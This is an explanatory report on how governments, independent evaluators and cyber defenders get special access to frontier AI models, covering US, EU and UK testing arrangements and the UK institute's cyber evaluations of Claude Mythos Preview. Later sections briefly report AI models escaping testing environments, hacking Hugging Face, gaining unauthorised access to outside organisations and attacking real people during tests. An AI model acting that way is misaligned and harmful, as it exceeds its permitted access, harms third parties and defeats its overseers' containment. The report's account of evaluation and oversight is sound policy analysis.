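# Access to Frontier AI Models for Governments, Independent Evaluators and Cyber Defenders

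## What is special access to a frontier AI model, and who gets it?

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability of its time. The companies that develop these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, sell public access to most of them. Special access is additional access that a developer gives to chosen outsiders, such as use of a model some weeks before its release or a version that does not refuse dangerous requests. Three groups get it. Governments want to know what a new model can do, independent evaluators test whether the model is safe and whether the developer's claims about it are accurate, and cyber defenders use the model to find flaws in software before attackers do.

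Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Position Paper*, describe any access arrangement by which part of the model the developer shares, what the recipient may do with it, and which group the recipient belongs to. The parts and permissions are technical, and they are hard to understand without some idea of what a model physically is.

### Models, weights and safeguards

A frontier model is a neural network. Training adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that store what it has learned and determine how it turns an input into an output. The weights are a file that can be copied like any other. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) distinguishes the model from the system that a developer builds around it, with a user interface, data connections and safety filters.

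Developers train the model itself to refuse harmful requests. Around it they add classifiers (programs that screen inputs and outputs) and monitoring that lets staff notice abusive customers and block their accounts. These safeguards depend on the developer keeping control of the weights, because anyone who has them can run the model without the filters and retrain it until it stops refusing. Developers of closed models therefore keep the weights on their own servers and let customers use the model over the internet. Anyone may download an open-weight model, so there is little special access left to grant.

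Customers use a closed model through either a chat product or an application programming interface (API), which connects the customer's own software to the developer's servers. Bucknall and Trager (2023) note in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* that an API lets customers automate requests and may also let them adjust how the model picks each next word, such as how random the choice is. Some developers also sell fine-tuning, which is further training on the customer's own examples. In each case, the safeguards stay on, the developer limits the number of requests, and the customer cannot see the network's inner workings.

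### From GPT-2 to structured access

Developers have sometimes given model weights to outsiders. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion weights that could write coherent paragraphs on most subjects, but declined to release it. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI cited the danger of "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale" and published a much smaller version instead. In May it named the two approaches it was using. "Staged release" meant publishing progressively larger versions, with time between them for people to study each one. "Partnership-based sharing" meant giving the unpublished versions to selected researchers.

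By August four research organisations were working with the full model. Cornell University studied whether people believe machine-written text, and the Middlebury Institute studied how terrorists might exploit the model. The University of Oregon looked for biases, and the University of Texas at Austin tried to tell GPT-2's writing from a person's. The Cornell work gave some support to the original worry. In one group of readers, 72% found GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real ones from the New York Times. By then, though, OpenAI had also spoken with more than five groups that had built their own copies of GPT-2. It released the full model on 5 November 2019 (Synced, *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model*, 2019) and reported that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". The delay had allowed nine months for study, and could not have allowed much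 more because other groups had already copied the model.

Toby Shevlane, then at the University of Oxford, thought the method had a deeper flaw. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) calls GPT-2's release "selective disclosure", meaning that the developer chooses which information to publish and hopes that good uses follow. He objects that no amount of information is right for a technology with both good and bad uses, because users either know too little to run the software or know enough to do anything with it. He cites DialoGPT, a chatbot whose makers at Microsoft published it without the last piece of code needed to produce text because they worried about offensive output. Users could do nothing with the model unless they found a substitute for the missing code online, which gave them full use of it. A developer also cannot take information back or stop one recipient from passing it to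 another.

Shevlane's alternative starts from the observation that a model is both a file and a tool, so a developer can let people use it without giving them the file. His early example is GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, which OpenAI offered only through a web page and an API. OpenAI approved the users, sorted uses into safe, forbidden and case-by-case, monitored what customers did, and could cut them off or change the rules later. Shevlane concedes that this lets the developer decide who may do what, but says governments or independent bodies could set the rules of access and leave the developer to carry them out.

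Structured access solved a problem for developers, but it meant researchers could no longer inspect the internals of the models they wanted to study. Bucknall and Trager surveyed published papers and interviewed AI researchers to find out what access they needed. They identified five kinds: sampling (sending prompts and reading answers), fine-tuning, inspecting the internals, modifying them, and background information such as training data. They found that researchers had dropped some projects because they lacked access, and that needs varied widely by field. Most evaluations at the time required little more than sampling, while interpretability research, which tries to explain how a network arrives at its outputs, often required reading and altering the internals. They proposed a "research API" that would give trusted researchers the minimum access sufficient for their work.

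### What a developer can add

In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) sort what special access can add into three categories: access to the model, information about it, and time. They combine these into three levels, AL1 to AL3.

Access time matters most before a model's release, because a later warning can no longer change the decision to release it. Outsiders may get no early access, a few days, or more than 20 working days.

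The developer can also remove safeguards by switching off the classifiers or supplying a "helpful-only" version of the model, which was never trained to refuse requests. With safeguards in place, a tester may mistake a model's refusal to explain how to attack a power grid for a lack of knowledge, and report that a dangerous ability is absent. Access to the reasoning the model writes before its answer also helps testers avoid this mistake, because it may show whether the model refused, failed, or did worse than it could have.

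The next level of access is to the model's internals. These include the probability that the network assigns to each possible next word, its activations (the intermediate values it computes on the way to an answer) and its gradients, which measure how a small change in each weight would change the result. The last kind of access is to company documents about what went into the training data, how the safeguards work and what the developer's own tests found. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, call this "outside-the-box" access. An evaluator might get as little as a yes-or-no assurance about the developer's own test results. Charnock and colleagues mention that OpenAI assured METR, a non-profit evaluator, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results.

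For depth of access to the model itself, researchers have borrowed three terms from software testing:

- **Black-box access** lets an outsider send inputs to the model and read its outputs. An ordinary customer has this much.
- **Grey-box access** adds a limited view of the internals, or a limited power to change them. An evaluator might see word probabilities and some activations but not the weights.
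- **White-box access** lets the outsider see and change everything, weights included. It permits the strongest tests, because an evaluator can use the gradients to search for inputs that cause harmful behaviour instead of guessing at prompts.

The boundaries between access levels are partly a matter of convention. Casper and colleagues, for instance, count fine-tuning as white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues classify its simpler forms as grey-box. An auditor can also have white-box access without receiving the weights file. Casper and colleagues describe a "de facto" version in which the auditor can run any test on the weights but cannot copy them.

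Under Charnock and colleagues' scheme, removing a model's safeguards does not make access to it deeper. Someone using a helpful-only model with no classifiers still only sends and reads text, so they have black-box access, though to a far more dangerous tool. How much of the model a person can see is separate from how much it will do for them, and the three groups want different combinations of the two.

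### Governments, evaluators and defenders

The division into three groups comes from Louise Marie Hurel, a researcher at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. In RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* (June 2026), she separated the groups by why each wants access, but noted that debates about national security mix them together.

Governments say they should be able to "see" and assess a model. Hurel's main example is the voluntary preview that the US government gets before everyone else under *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026). This access produces an official assessment. The officials who read it benefit first, because they learn what threats to prepare for, and the public benefits to the extent that those officials act on it. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which assessed 30 models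 between 2023 and 2025, do much of this work.

Independent evaluators provide assurance from outside both the developer and the state. They include METR and Apollo Research, which specialises in testing whether models covertly pursue goals the developer did not intend. Hurel and colleagues list what evaluators look for: dangerous capabilities, a tendency to deceive or sabotage, safeguards that fail under attack, and how much real help a malicious person would get. Evaluators use their access to produce a report for customers, regulators and others who cannot test the model themselves. The developer also benefits, because its safety claims become easier to believe and it gets extra testing capacity. Because a report's value depends on the access behind it, Casper and colleagues want auditors to disclose what access they had. Finding nothing after a few days of black-box queries is weaker evidence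 than finding nothing after a month with access to the model's internals.

Defenders find and fix vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker could use, in the systems they protect. Hurel points to Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected organisations access to its Mythos model. When this work succeeds, it produces a patch that benefits the defender's own organisation and then everyone else who runs the same software, most of whom will never know that a model was involved. These users do not have to trust the defender's judgment the way readers of an evaluation must trust the evaluator's, because the software's maintainers can check whether the patch fixes the vulnerability.

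Cyber defenders are also the newest group to get special access. All four of OpenAI's research partners in 2019 studied GPT-2 or its effects, and that model was not capable enough to help secure a network. Irregular, a security firm that tests AI models, dates the change to 2025 in *The Rise of Autonomous Vulnerability Research Capabilities in LLMs*. Its evidence includes a US government competition for systems that find and patch flaws automatically, in which the finalists detected 86% of the planted flaws, up from 37% a year earlier.

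### Studying a model and using it

Governments and evaluators study the model, while defenders use it to study their own software. This difference affects nearly everything a developer might grant. Someone studying a model may need its internals, its documentation and several versions to compare, most of them before release. A defender has little use for gradients, but benefits from a capable model that does not refuse to discuss attacks, enough capacity to work through a large body of code, and access that lasts as long as there is code to protect.

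Evaluation and defensive use can look the same at the interface. Much evaluation is sampling, so an evaluator and a defender may both ask the model to find a way into a particular program and get the same answer. They are easier to tell apart by what each learns if the model finds nothing. The evaluator has still learned something about the model, but the defender has learned little, since the program may be secure or the model may not be good enough.

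The National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency for electronic intelligence, is hard to classify as either studying or using the model. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that the NSA was using Mythos, although the Defense Department, to which it belongs, had moved in February to cut off Anthropic. Axios could not establish how the agency was using the model, only that other organisations with access mostly scanned their own systems. According to eWeek's *NSA Tests Anthropic's Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws*, the agency was looking for vulnerabilities in Microsoft's software and comparing Mythos with its other tools. The comparison is study, while the search for vulnerabilities is use, at least if Microsoft is told about them. Some exercises are plainly both. The Next Web's *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) relays an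 official's account of a trial in which the model found weaknesses in highly sensitive networks within hours, which is evidence of Mythos' abilities and also gives the networks' owners a list of repairs.

So the distinction is better for classifying activities than organisations, and one organisation can need two sets of terms. The NSA's case also shows that the three-way division is incomplete. An intelligence agency could keep a flaw it finds for its own break-ins, which would be neither assessment nor defence.

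Irregular's work as an evaluator shows the same overlap. For *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, it tested an OpenAI model without the public version's cyber safeguards. In one set of 197 challenges, the model had to break into current, off-the-shelf software and devices with no planted flaws. It succeeded 19 times and discovered several zero-days, flaws that the maintainers did not know about. One, in a widely used database server, let someone with a read-only account run commands on the machine. Another let a malicious app on certain phones read, change or delete other apps' files.

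Irregular's testing was a study of the model, because failures counted as findings too. The 178 challenges that the model did not solve supported the firm's conclusion that the model struggles against hardened targets. But the testing also uncovered flaws in real software, as a defender's search would. The same thing had happened in 2025, when an evaluation system that Irregular had built to observe models' behaviour found three zero-days in two open-source projects. The firm reported the flaws from both rounds of testing to the parties concerned, and worked with the maintainers of the two open-source projects on fixes. An evaluator that tests models on real software therefore needs an evaluator's access, but it also has a duty to disclose any flaws the model finds, as a defender does.

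## How do governments get to test a model before release?

A closed model runs on its developer's servers, so a government that wants to test it before release needs the developer to give it access. The United States and the United Kingdom ask for access, and most leading developers agree. The European Union has been able to demand access since August 2026, but its law does not require developers to submit a new model for testing before they release it. So none of the three has a legal right to test every frontier model before release.

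### The CAISI agreements

In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, then a new office in the Commerce Department, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let it test their major new models before and after release. No law required the companies to sign. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed the office CAISI and kept it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and technical standards and does not regulate AI companies.

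On 5 May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with three more developers: Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to match the commerce secretary's instructions and the administration's AI strategy. The agreements cover research and evaluations before and after release.

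Developers "frequently" give CAISI reduced-safeguard models, which lack some or all of the public version's protections. These models keep testers from mistaking refusals for inability. They are also closer to what a foreign intelligence service would have if it stole a model's weights and removed the safeguards.

The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, meaning premises and computers that the government has cleared for secret information. Some tests would be hard to run anywhere else. For example, a tester checking whether a model's advice on building a nuclear weapon is correct may have to compare it with secret facts, which the tester cannot enter into a company's ordinary servers. Specialists from other parts of the government can join CAISI's evaluations. They give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), an interagency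 group that CAISI convenes.

By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models. The total seems to include models already on sale, so it does not show how often CAISI tests a model before release. NIST's announcement also contains no minimum testing time and no penalty for developers that do not take part. Meta was one developer that had not signed an agreement. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reported that in late June the White House was still urging Meta to submit its models, as OpenAI, Google and others did.

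### What Executive Order 14409 adds

By then the White House had begun to set up a second route, run by different agencies. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. While carrying out the order, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

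Section 3 of the order, as printed in the Federal Register, gave officials 60 days to produce a classified test of models' cyber capabilities and a voluntary framework for developers. It put three departments in the lead: the Treasury; the Defense Department, through the director of the NSA; and Homeland Security, through the director of its cybersecurity agency, CISA. The order lists the Commerce Department, where CAISI sits, only among those to consult.

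The order also covers fewer subjects than the CAISI agreements, because its test concerns only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside the order, although CAISI could still examine the model under an agreement with its developer.

**The benchmark and the threshold.** Section 3(a) calls for a "classified benchmarking process" to measure a model's capability in cyber operations, and for a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". On a close reading, it gives the NSA director the power to set that threshold after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and Defense Department officials. Section 3(b)(i) mentions only "the Federal Government" as deciding whether a particular model is covered, though the official who sets a secret threshold is the obvious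 one to apply it.

Classifying the tasks makes it harder for a developer to train a model to do well or badly on them. It also means that a developer may not know in advance whether its model will count. Officials are to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so the government decides how much to share.

**The offer of access.** Under section 3(b), the framework lets a developer ask whether a model it is still developing is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to give the model to "other trusted partners". These are organisations that get the model early so they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure, and the developer and the government choose them together. The word "other" suggests that the order's drafters saw the government as the first trusted partner.

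The order's 30-day window for government access comes before a model's release to trusted partners. The public release may come weeks or months later, and the order sets no limit on that gap. Many reports instead described the window as the 30 days before public release. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, for instance, says the government gets access to models "for up to 30 days before they're released".

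Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that offered the government three days would still comply with the order. The full thirty days would give the government about 21 working days, just enough for the longest testing time in Charnock and colleagues' scheme of access levels.

The order makes access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure, but leaves the actual rules to the framework. These requirements are mainly duties for the government as the recipient. Insider risk, for example, is the danger that an official with legitimate access copies the model or leaks what the agency has learned.

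The order's protections apply to covered models, but officials have to examine a model before they can tell whether it is covered. The order lists no protections for that first examination, though the framework may supply them.

Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit to develop or release a model. An agency therefore cannot use section 3 to hold back a release, even if its tests go badly for the developer. The clause does not stop Congress from passing a licensing law or agencies from using their powers under other laws.

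Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden note in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that the order contains no penalties for developers that decline to take part. But they warn that declining may put a company at a disadvantage when it seeks government contracts, early access to federal cybersecurity resources or a place among the trusted partners. They also advise developers to obtain security clearances for staff who will deal with the classified evaluations. The disadvantage in contracting probably matters most to companies that already sell to the government.

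### One model's path through the order

Suppose a developer is training a model in the winter of 2026–27. It plans to give the model to the security teams of some banks and hospitals on 1 March and to sell it to everyone from 1 May. If the developer takes part at every stage, the process runs like this:

1. The developer tells the government about the model while it is still in development, and asks whether it is covered.
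2. Officials assess its cyber capabilities with the classified benchmark. If the model falls below the threshold, the order asks nothing more of the developer.
3. If the model is above the threshold, the developer offers access under the framework's protections. The 30-day window can open on 30 January at the earliest.
4. The developer and the government choose the banks and hospitals that will get the model early.
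5. Those partners receive it on 1 March, and the public on 1 May.

Under the order's timing, officials can see the model 91 days before the public does, and they have time to learn what it can do before they help decide who else should have it. On the common misreading, step 3 would begin on 1 April, a month after the banks and hospitals had started using the model.

The developer can withdraw at any step. If it doesn't ask in step 1, the government may not get access to the model until everyone else does, unless CAISI has tested it under an agreement. If officials find in February that the model can break into bank networks, they can tell the developer and ask for a delay or stronger safeguards, but the order gives them no power to require either.

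### The framework since August 2026

The White House met its 1 August deadline. Axios reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft of the framework. According to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, these three companies and Meta had not seen the details of the final version before 4 August, when White House staff briefed the industry. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, names OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among the companies that reviewed it that day. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that staff from the chipmaker Nvidia also took part and that open-source models came up.

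The White House chose not to publish the framework, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that it was still unpublished. Outsiders know from the order which subjects the framework should cover, but not what its rules are. Semafor reported that the framework was expected to mirror evaluations already under way. If it does, it mostly formalizes testing that developers had already accepted and gives the NSA a larger role in it.

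Little is public about how the government has used this process. In late August the NSA's deputy director said that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). That goes further than the order, which offers access only to covered models. The remark makes more sense if it describes the screening stage, since the agency cannot tell which models are above its threshold without examining some that are below it. The order does not require anyone to announce that a model is covered, so a model could go through the whole process without the public knowing.

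### The EU's power to demand access

Under the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, the AI Office can fine a developer that refuses to give it access to a model. The Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. Neither CAISI nor the NSA has this power under the American arrangements. The Office is meant to question the developer before requesting access to the model.

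Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission require a developer to provide the documents it must keep under the Act, along with any other information the Commission needs to check compliance. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company before the request is sent. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls this power "the foundation of the enforcement architecture", because the AI Office cannot judge compliance without reliable information on how a model was trained and what it can do.

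The European Commission's *Article 92* contains the power to test. The AI Office must first consult the AI Board, where the member states are represented, and it needs one of two grounds:

- The information it obtained under Article 91 is not enough to show whether the developer is complying with the Act.
- It wants to investigate a systemic risk, the Act's term for the large-scale harm that the most capable models might cause across the EU. An alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts is the main example of what might prompt this.

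The Commission may then request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. The request must state the reasons, a deadline and the fines for refusal. The Commission may also appoint independent experts to test the model on its behalf.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted by the European Commission on 20 July, specifies how far access through "other technical means" can go. Depending on the evaluation's purpose, it may include the model's weights, the computers that host it, and the ability to inspect and change the system while it is running. It may extend to everything the developer's own employees can see. This level of access is known as white-box access. The American order refers only to "access" and does not specify its depth.

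The regulation also addresses ways a developer could undermine the test while formally complying. A developer must not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation, and the Commission can set minimum speeds so that a slow connection does not use up the testing time. The Commission can also make the developer turn off logging of the evaluators' activity where the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality require it. A developer that could read the test prompts would learn what the Commission suspected and might adjust the model before testing ended.

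Outside experts must also meet conditions. The Commission considers whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether they have had contracts with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. A contract does not automatically disqualify them. This flexibility may be necessary, since many people who have tested frontier models did so by working with the companies. Developers can object in writing to an appointment. The Commission can choose experts through an open call, keep a standing list, or appoint members of the scientific panel directly.

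The AI Office may need them. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the staff of the office's evaluation unit at 36.

### What the EU can do before a release

Article 92 gives the AI Office powers of investigation that are not tied to a model's launch. A developer preparing a new model has no duty under the article to submit it and wait for a result. The AI Office must first learn of a problem or find a company's answers inadequate, then consult the Board and send a request that states its reasons. These steps may take longer than the few weeks between the end of training and release.

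The Commission has one tool that could stop a release. Under Article 5 of the July regulation, it can order urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, when there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. It needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to one on a first examination, but it would have to know enough about an unreleased model to make that finding. Section 3 of the American order contains no similar power.

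It is also unclear how far the Act applies to a developer's own testing, a question raised by two incidents in the summer of 2026. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. If it does not, the AI Office's strongest powers may not apply when a pre-release test would take place.

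### Which EU powers are in use

The powers took effect on 2 August 2026. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists them: requesting information, obtaining access to models, requiring corrective measures, and fining a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% limit is the higher one for any company with turnover above €500 million.

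The Commission used the first of these within weeks. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Until then, Mätzler had found the office "very cooperative". Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, described the requests in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevented theft of the models, how much access they gave to outside evaluators, what they did with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitored use after release. It also sent copyright questions to more than 30 companies. Virkkunen did not name the developers that received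 the security questions.

According to Euractiv, if a company ignored such a request, the Commission would send a second one, and could fine the company only if it failed to answer that too.

In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that the Commission could evaluate models and "in extreme cases" restrict, withdraw or recall them (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). News emerged in October that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) cites Euronews as reporting that the office had found the documents the two companies volunteered about the summer's incidents insufficient. Virkkunen said the requests dealt with security, external evaluation and monitoring. Those are the same subjects as in August, so she may have been talking about the same letters.

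All of these are uses of Article 91. By early December, there was no public sign that the AI Office had demanded access to a model under Article 92. Its questions about outside evaluators suggest that it could also get evidence by checking whether developers already give competent outsiders access. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, also covers external evaluation.

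### The UK's voluntary route

AISI, the UK's testing body, has no legal power to demand access to a model. Developers voluntarily let it test frontier models before release, as they do with CAISI. Levi and colleagues still think the British arrangement gives government a more established role in evaluation than the American order does.

Developers and other governments take AISI's results seriously partly because it has tracked models' cyber capabilities since 2023, longer than most. The law firm Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment* notes that AISI could compare Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview with older models on the same tests. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and withheld it from general release because of its hacking ability. A developer has an interest in such claims about its own product being believed, so an outside check was useful. Anthropic gave AISI early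 access to the model.

### What AISI found in Claude Mythos Preview

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the AI Security Institute (AISI), describes two kinds of test. The first is the capture-the-flag challenge, a standard computer security exercise. The model has to find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag", which proves that it got in. AISI's challenges range from beginner to expert level. On the two harder levels, AISI ran each model five times on average and let it process up to 50 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write.

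Mythos Preview succeeded at the expert tasks 73% of the time. No model had been able to complete any of them before April 2025.

Each of these challenges tests a single skill, but a real attacker has to get through many stages in a row. AISI therefore built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising whole attacks. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network. An attack on it has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete them.

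Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts, which no model had done before. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The averages are better evidence of the difference between the models than the three full completions, because they count partial progress in every attempt.

A second range, "Cooling Tower", focuses on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. Mythos Preview got stuck on the range's ordinary office computers and did not finish, so the test revealed little about how well it could attack industrial controls in places like power stations and factories.

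### What the test networks left out

AISI's test networks had no active defenders and lacked some of the defensive software that companies commonly use. The model was not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm, and AISI had told it to attack and given it network access. AISI concluded that, with such access, Mythos Preview could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" without human help. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

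The test had no defenders, so the threat implied by its three-in-ten success rate depends on how well a real network is guarded. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success and nobody notices the failures, an attacker who tries five times has an 83% chance of getting through at least once. On a network with a competent security team, the first failed attempt might alert the defenders, and the attacker might not get a second.

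In another respect, the results probably understate the danger, because AISI limited each attempt on the ranges to 100 million tokens and a well-funded attacker could afford more. The model was still improving as it approached that limit, and AISI expects it would have got further with more tokens.

AISI's summary did not state how long it had the model or whether Anthropic had switched off any safeguards. Casper and colleagues wanted auditors to disclose such details. Without them, the model's failures are harder to interpret, because limited time or active safeguards may have contributed. Successes, such as taking over a network, still demonstrate what the model can do.

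The evaluation still gave the public independent evidence that Mythos Preview was a step beyond earlier models. AISI also used it to urge organisations to install security updates, control who can access their systems and keep detailed logs.

The results were also soon out of date. In May AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The rise from three to six on "The Last Ones" is by itself weak evidence that the newer version is more capable, because chance would produce a gap at least that large between two equally capable versions more than a third of the time. The "Cooling Tower" result is stronger evidence, because no model had completed that range before.

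AISI has also had trouble keeping its forecasts up to date. In November 2025 it estimated that models' cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than even the faster trend predicted. A government with a 30-day window may therefore produce a careful report on a version that the developer has already improved. Testing before release works best if the developer must also submit later versions for testing, and the CAISI agreements at least allow assessments after release.

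AISI plans to add monitoring, defensive software and a simulated response to attacks, because undefended networks are becoming too easy to attack for the tests to distinguish between the best models. More realistic testing also carries risks. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reported in August 2026 that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had attacked "real people and organizations" during AISI's tests. A government that tests models for hacking ability therefore has to keep them away from real systems during the tests.

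## What limits a government's use of its access?

A developer that lets a government test its model has to trust officials to use that access properly. In the EU, published law sets most of the limits on what officials can do. In the United States, the limits depend largely on a framework that the White House finished in August 2026 but did not publish, and on the conduct of the NSA, which has its own uses for the same models.

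### Secret tests and secret rules

The White House withholds the hacking benchmark, its threshold and the framework from the public. Executive Order 14409 does not require officials to publish the framework, Axios noted, and only participating companies get the details.

The White House declined to comment to Axios on that choice, and officials have said little in public about their reasons for either kind of secrecy. There is still a good case for classifying the benchmark. A realistic hacking test may include techniques that the NSA knows and most criminals don't. Attackers could learn from published tasks, and a foreign intelligence service could use detailed scores to identify the model most worth stealing.

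The reasons for keeping tests secret don't apply to the procedure for access. An attacker gains nothing from knowing how long officials may keep a model or how a developer can dispute a finding. The EU has published its rules for demanding access without publishing any test questions. AISI even published Claude Mythos Preview's scores and an outline of the networks the model attacked. If parts of the American framework describe secure facilities, officials could black them out.

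Smaller developers have the most immediate complaint. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, Nolan (2026) reported that only a handful of companies attended the August briefing. The framework reportedly covers closed models that are state-of-the-art and pose a national security risk, but her source said officials hadn't clearly defined either condition. A company approaching the frontier therefore can't tell whether its next model will be covered.

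The White House also left open-weight models out of the testing, and companies disagree about who benefits. Some observers told Nolan that the exclusion gives open-weight developers one less obstacle as they try to catch up. Others feared that customers would prefer closed models because the testing implies government approval. The administration is meanwhile promoting American open-source AI around the world, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026).

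Nolan points out that the exclusion also covers the Chinese open-weight models that worry Washington most. It may matter less for those models, because Chinese developers were unlikely to volunteer for American testing and CAISI can test their models after release, as it did with DeepSeek's. The exclusion matters more for American open-weight models, because a developer can't recall the weights if officials find a problem after publication.

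Researchers also lose out when a government doesn't publish its evaluations. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to two White House officials in June about reports that they had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) argues that published evaluations help other researchers and had warned businesses about security flaws in DeepSeek's models. Budd supported the NSA's involvement but asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, went further and told Nolan's readers that AI governance belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned".

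### The NSA as assessor and user

As Budd reads the order, the NSA director sets the threshold and decides when developers and researchers may see an assessment. The agency also wants to use the models for its own work. In August its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, asked for access to all of them and added that the agency was "going to take advantage of that".

DiMolfetta notes that "access" could mean using a model through the company's service, running a copy inside a government system, or testing the security of classified networks, and Kosiba did not specify which. The New York Times had reported that month that the NSA was trying out Mythos by testing the defences of US military networks and measuring how well the model could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. A separate directive in June required defence and intelligence agencies to get the most advanced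 models to their staff without delay.

These jobs create conflicting incentives. An assessor that finds a dangerous ability should want the developer to restrict it, but an agency that breaks into foreign networks may want to keep that ability available, at least in the version it uses. An agency that wants early access to many models also has a reason to set the threshold low. There is no public evidence that the NSA has let either interest affect its assessments, but outsiders would have trouble finding out because the threshold and results are secret.

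The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch an honest mistake.

The argument for giving the NSA this role is that its staff attack networks for a living and can recognise which of a model's skills would matter in a real operation. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) calls it the only federal agency with the expertise and staff to test top models. CAISI's 40 or more evaluations suggest that this is overstated, although CAISI also borrows specialists from elsewhere in government. The NSA could reduce the conflict and still use its expertise by separating the staff who assess models from those who use them. The framework may already require this separation, but the public can't check whether it does.

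### The request to pause cryptography research

The NSA breaks foreign codes and also protects the US government's own. A new way to break common encryption could therefore help with the first job and make the second harder. AI companies began to find such methods in 2026.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, published in July, reports that researchers using Mythos Preview found a serious weakness in HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. They also found a new attack on AES, a widely used cipher that scrambles data in repeated rounds, but it worked only on versions with fewer rounds than normal. Neither result affected systems in use.

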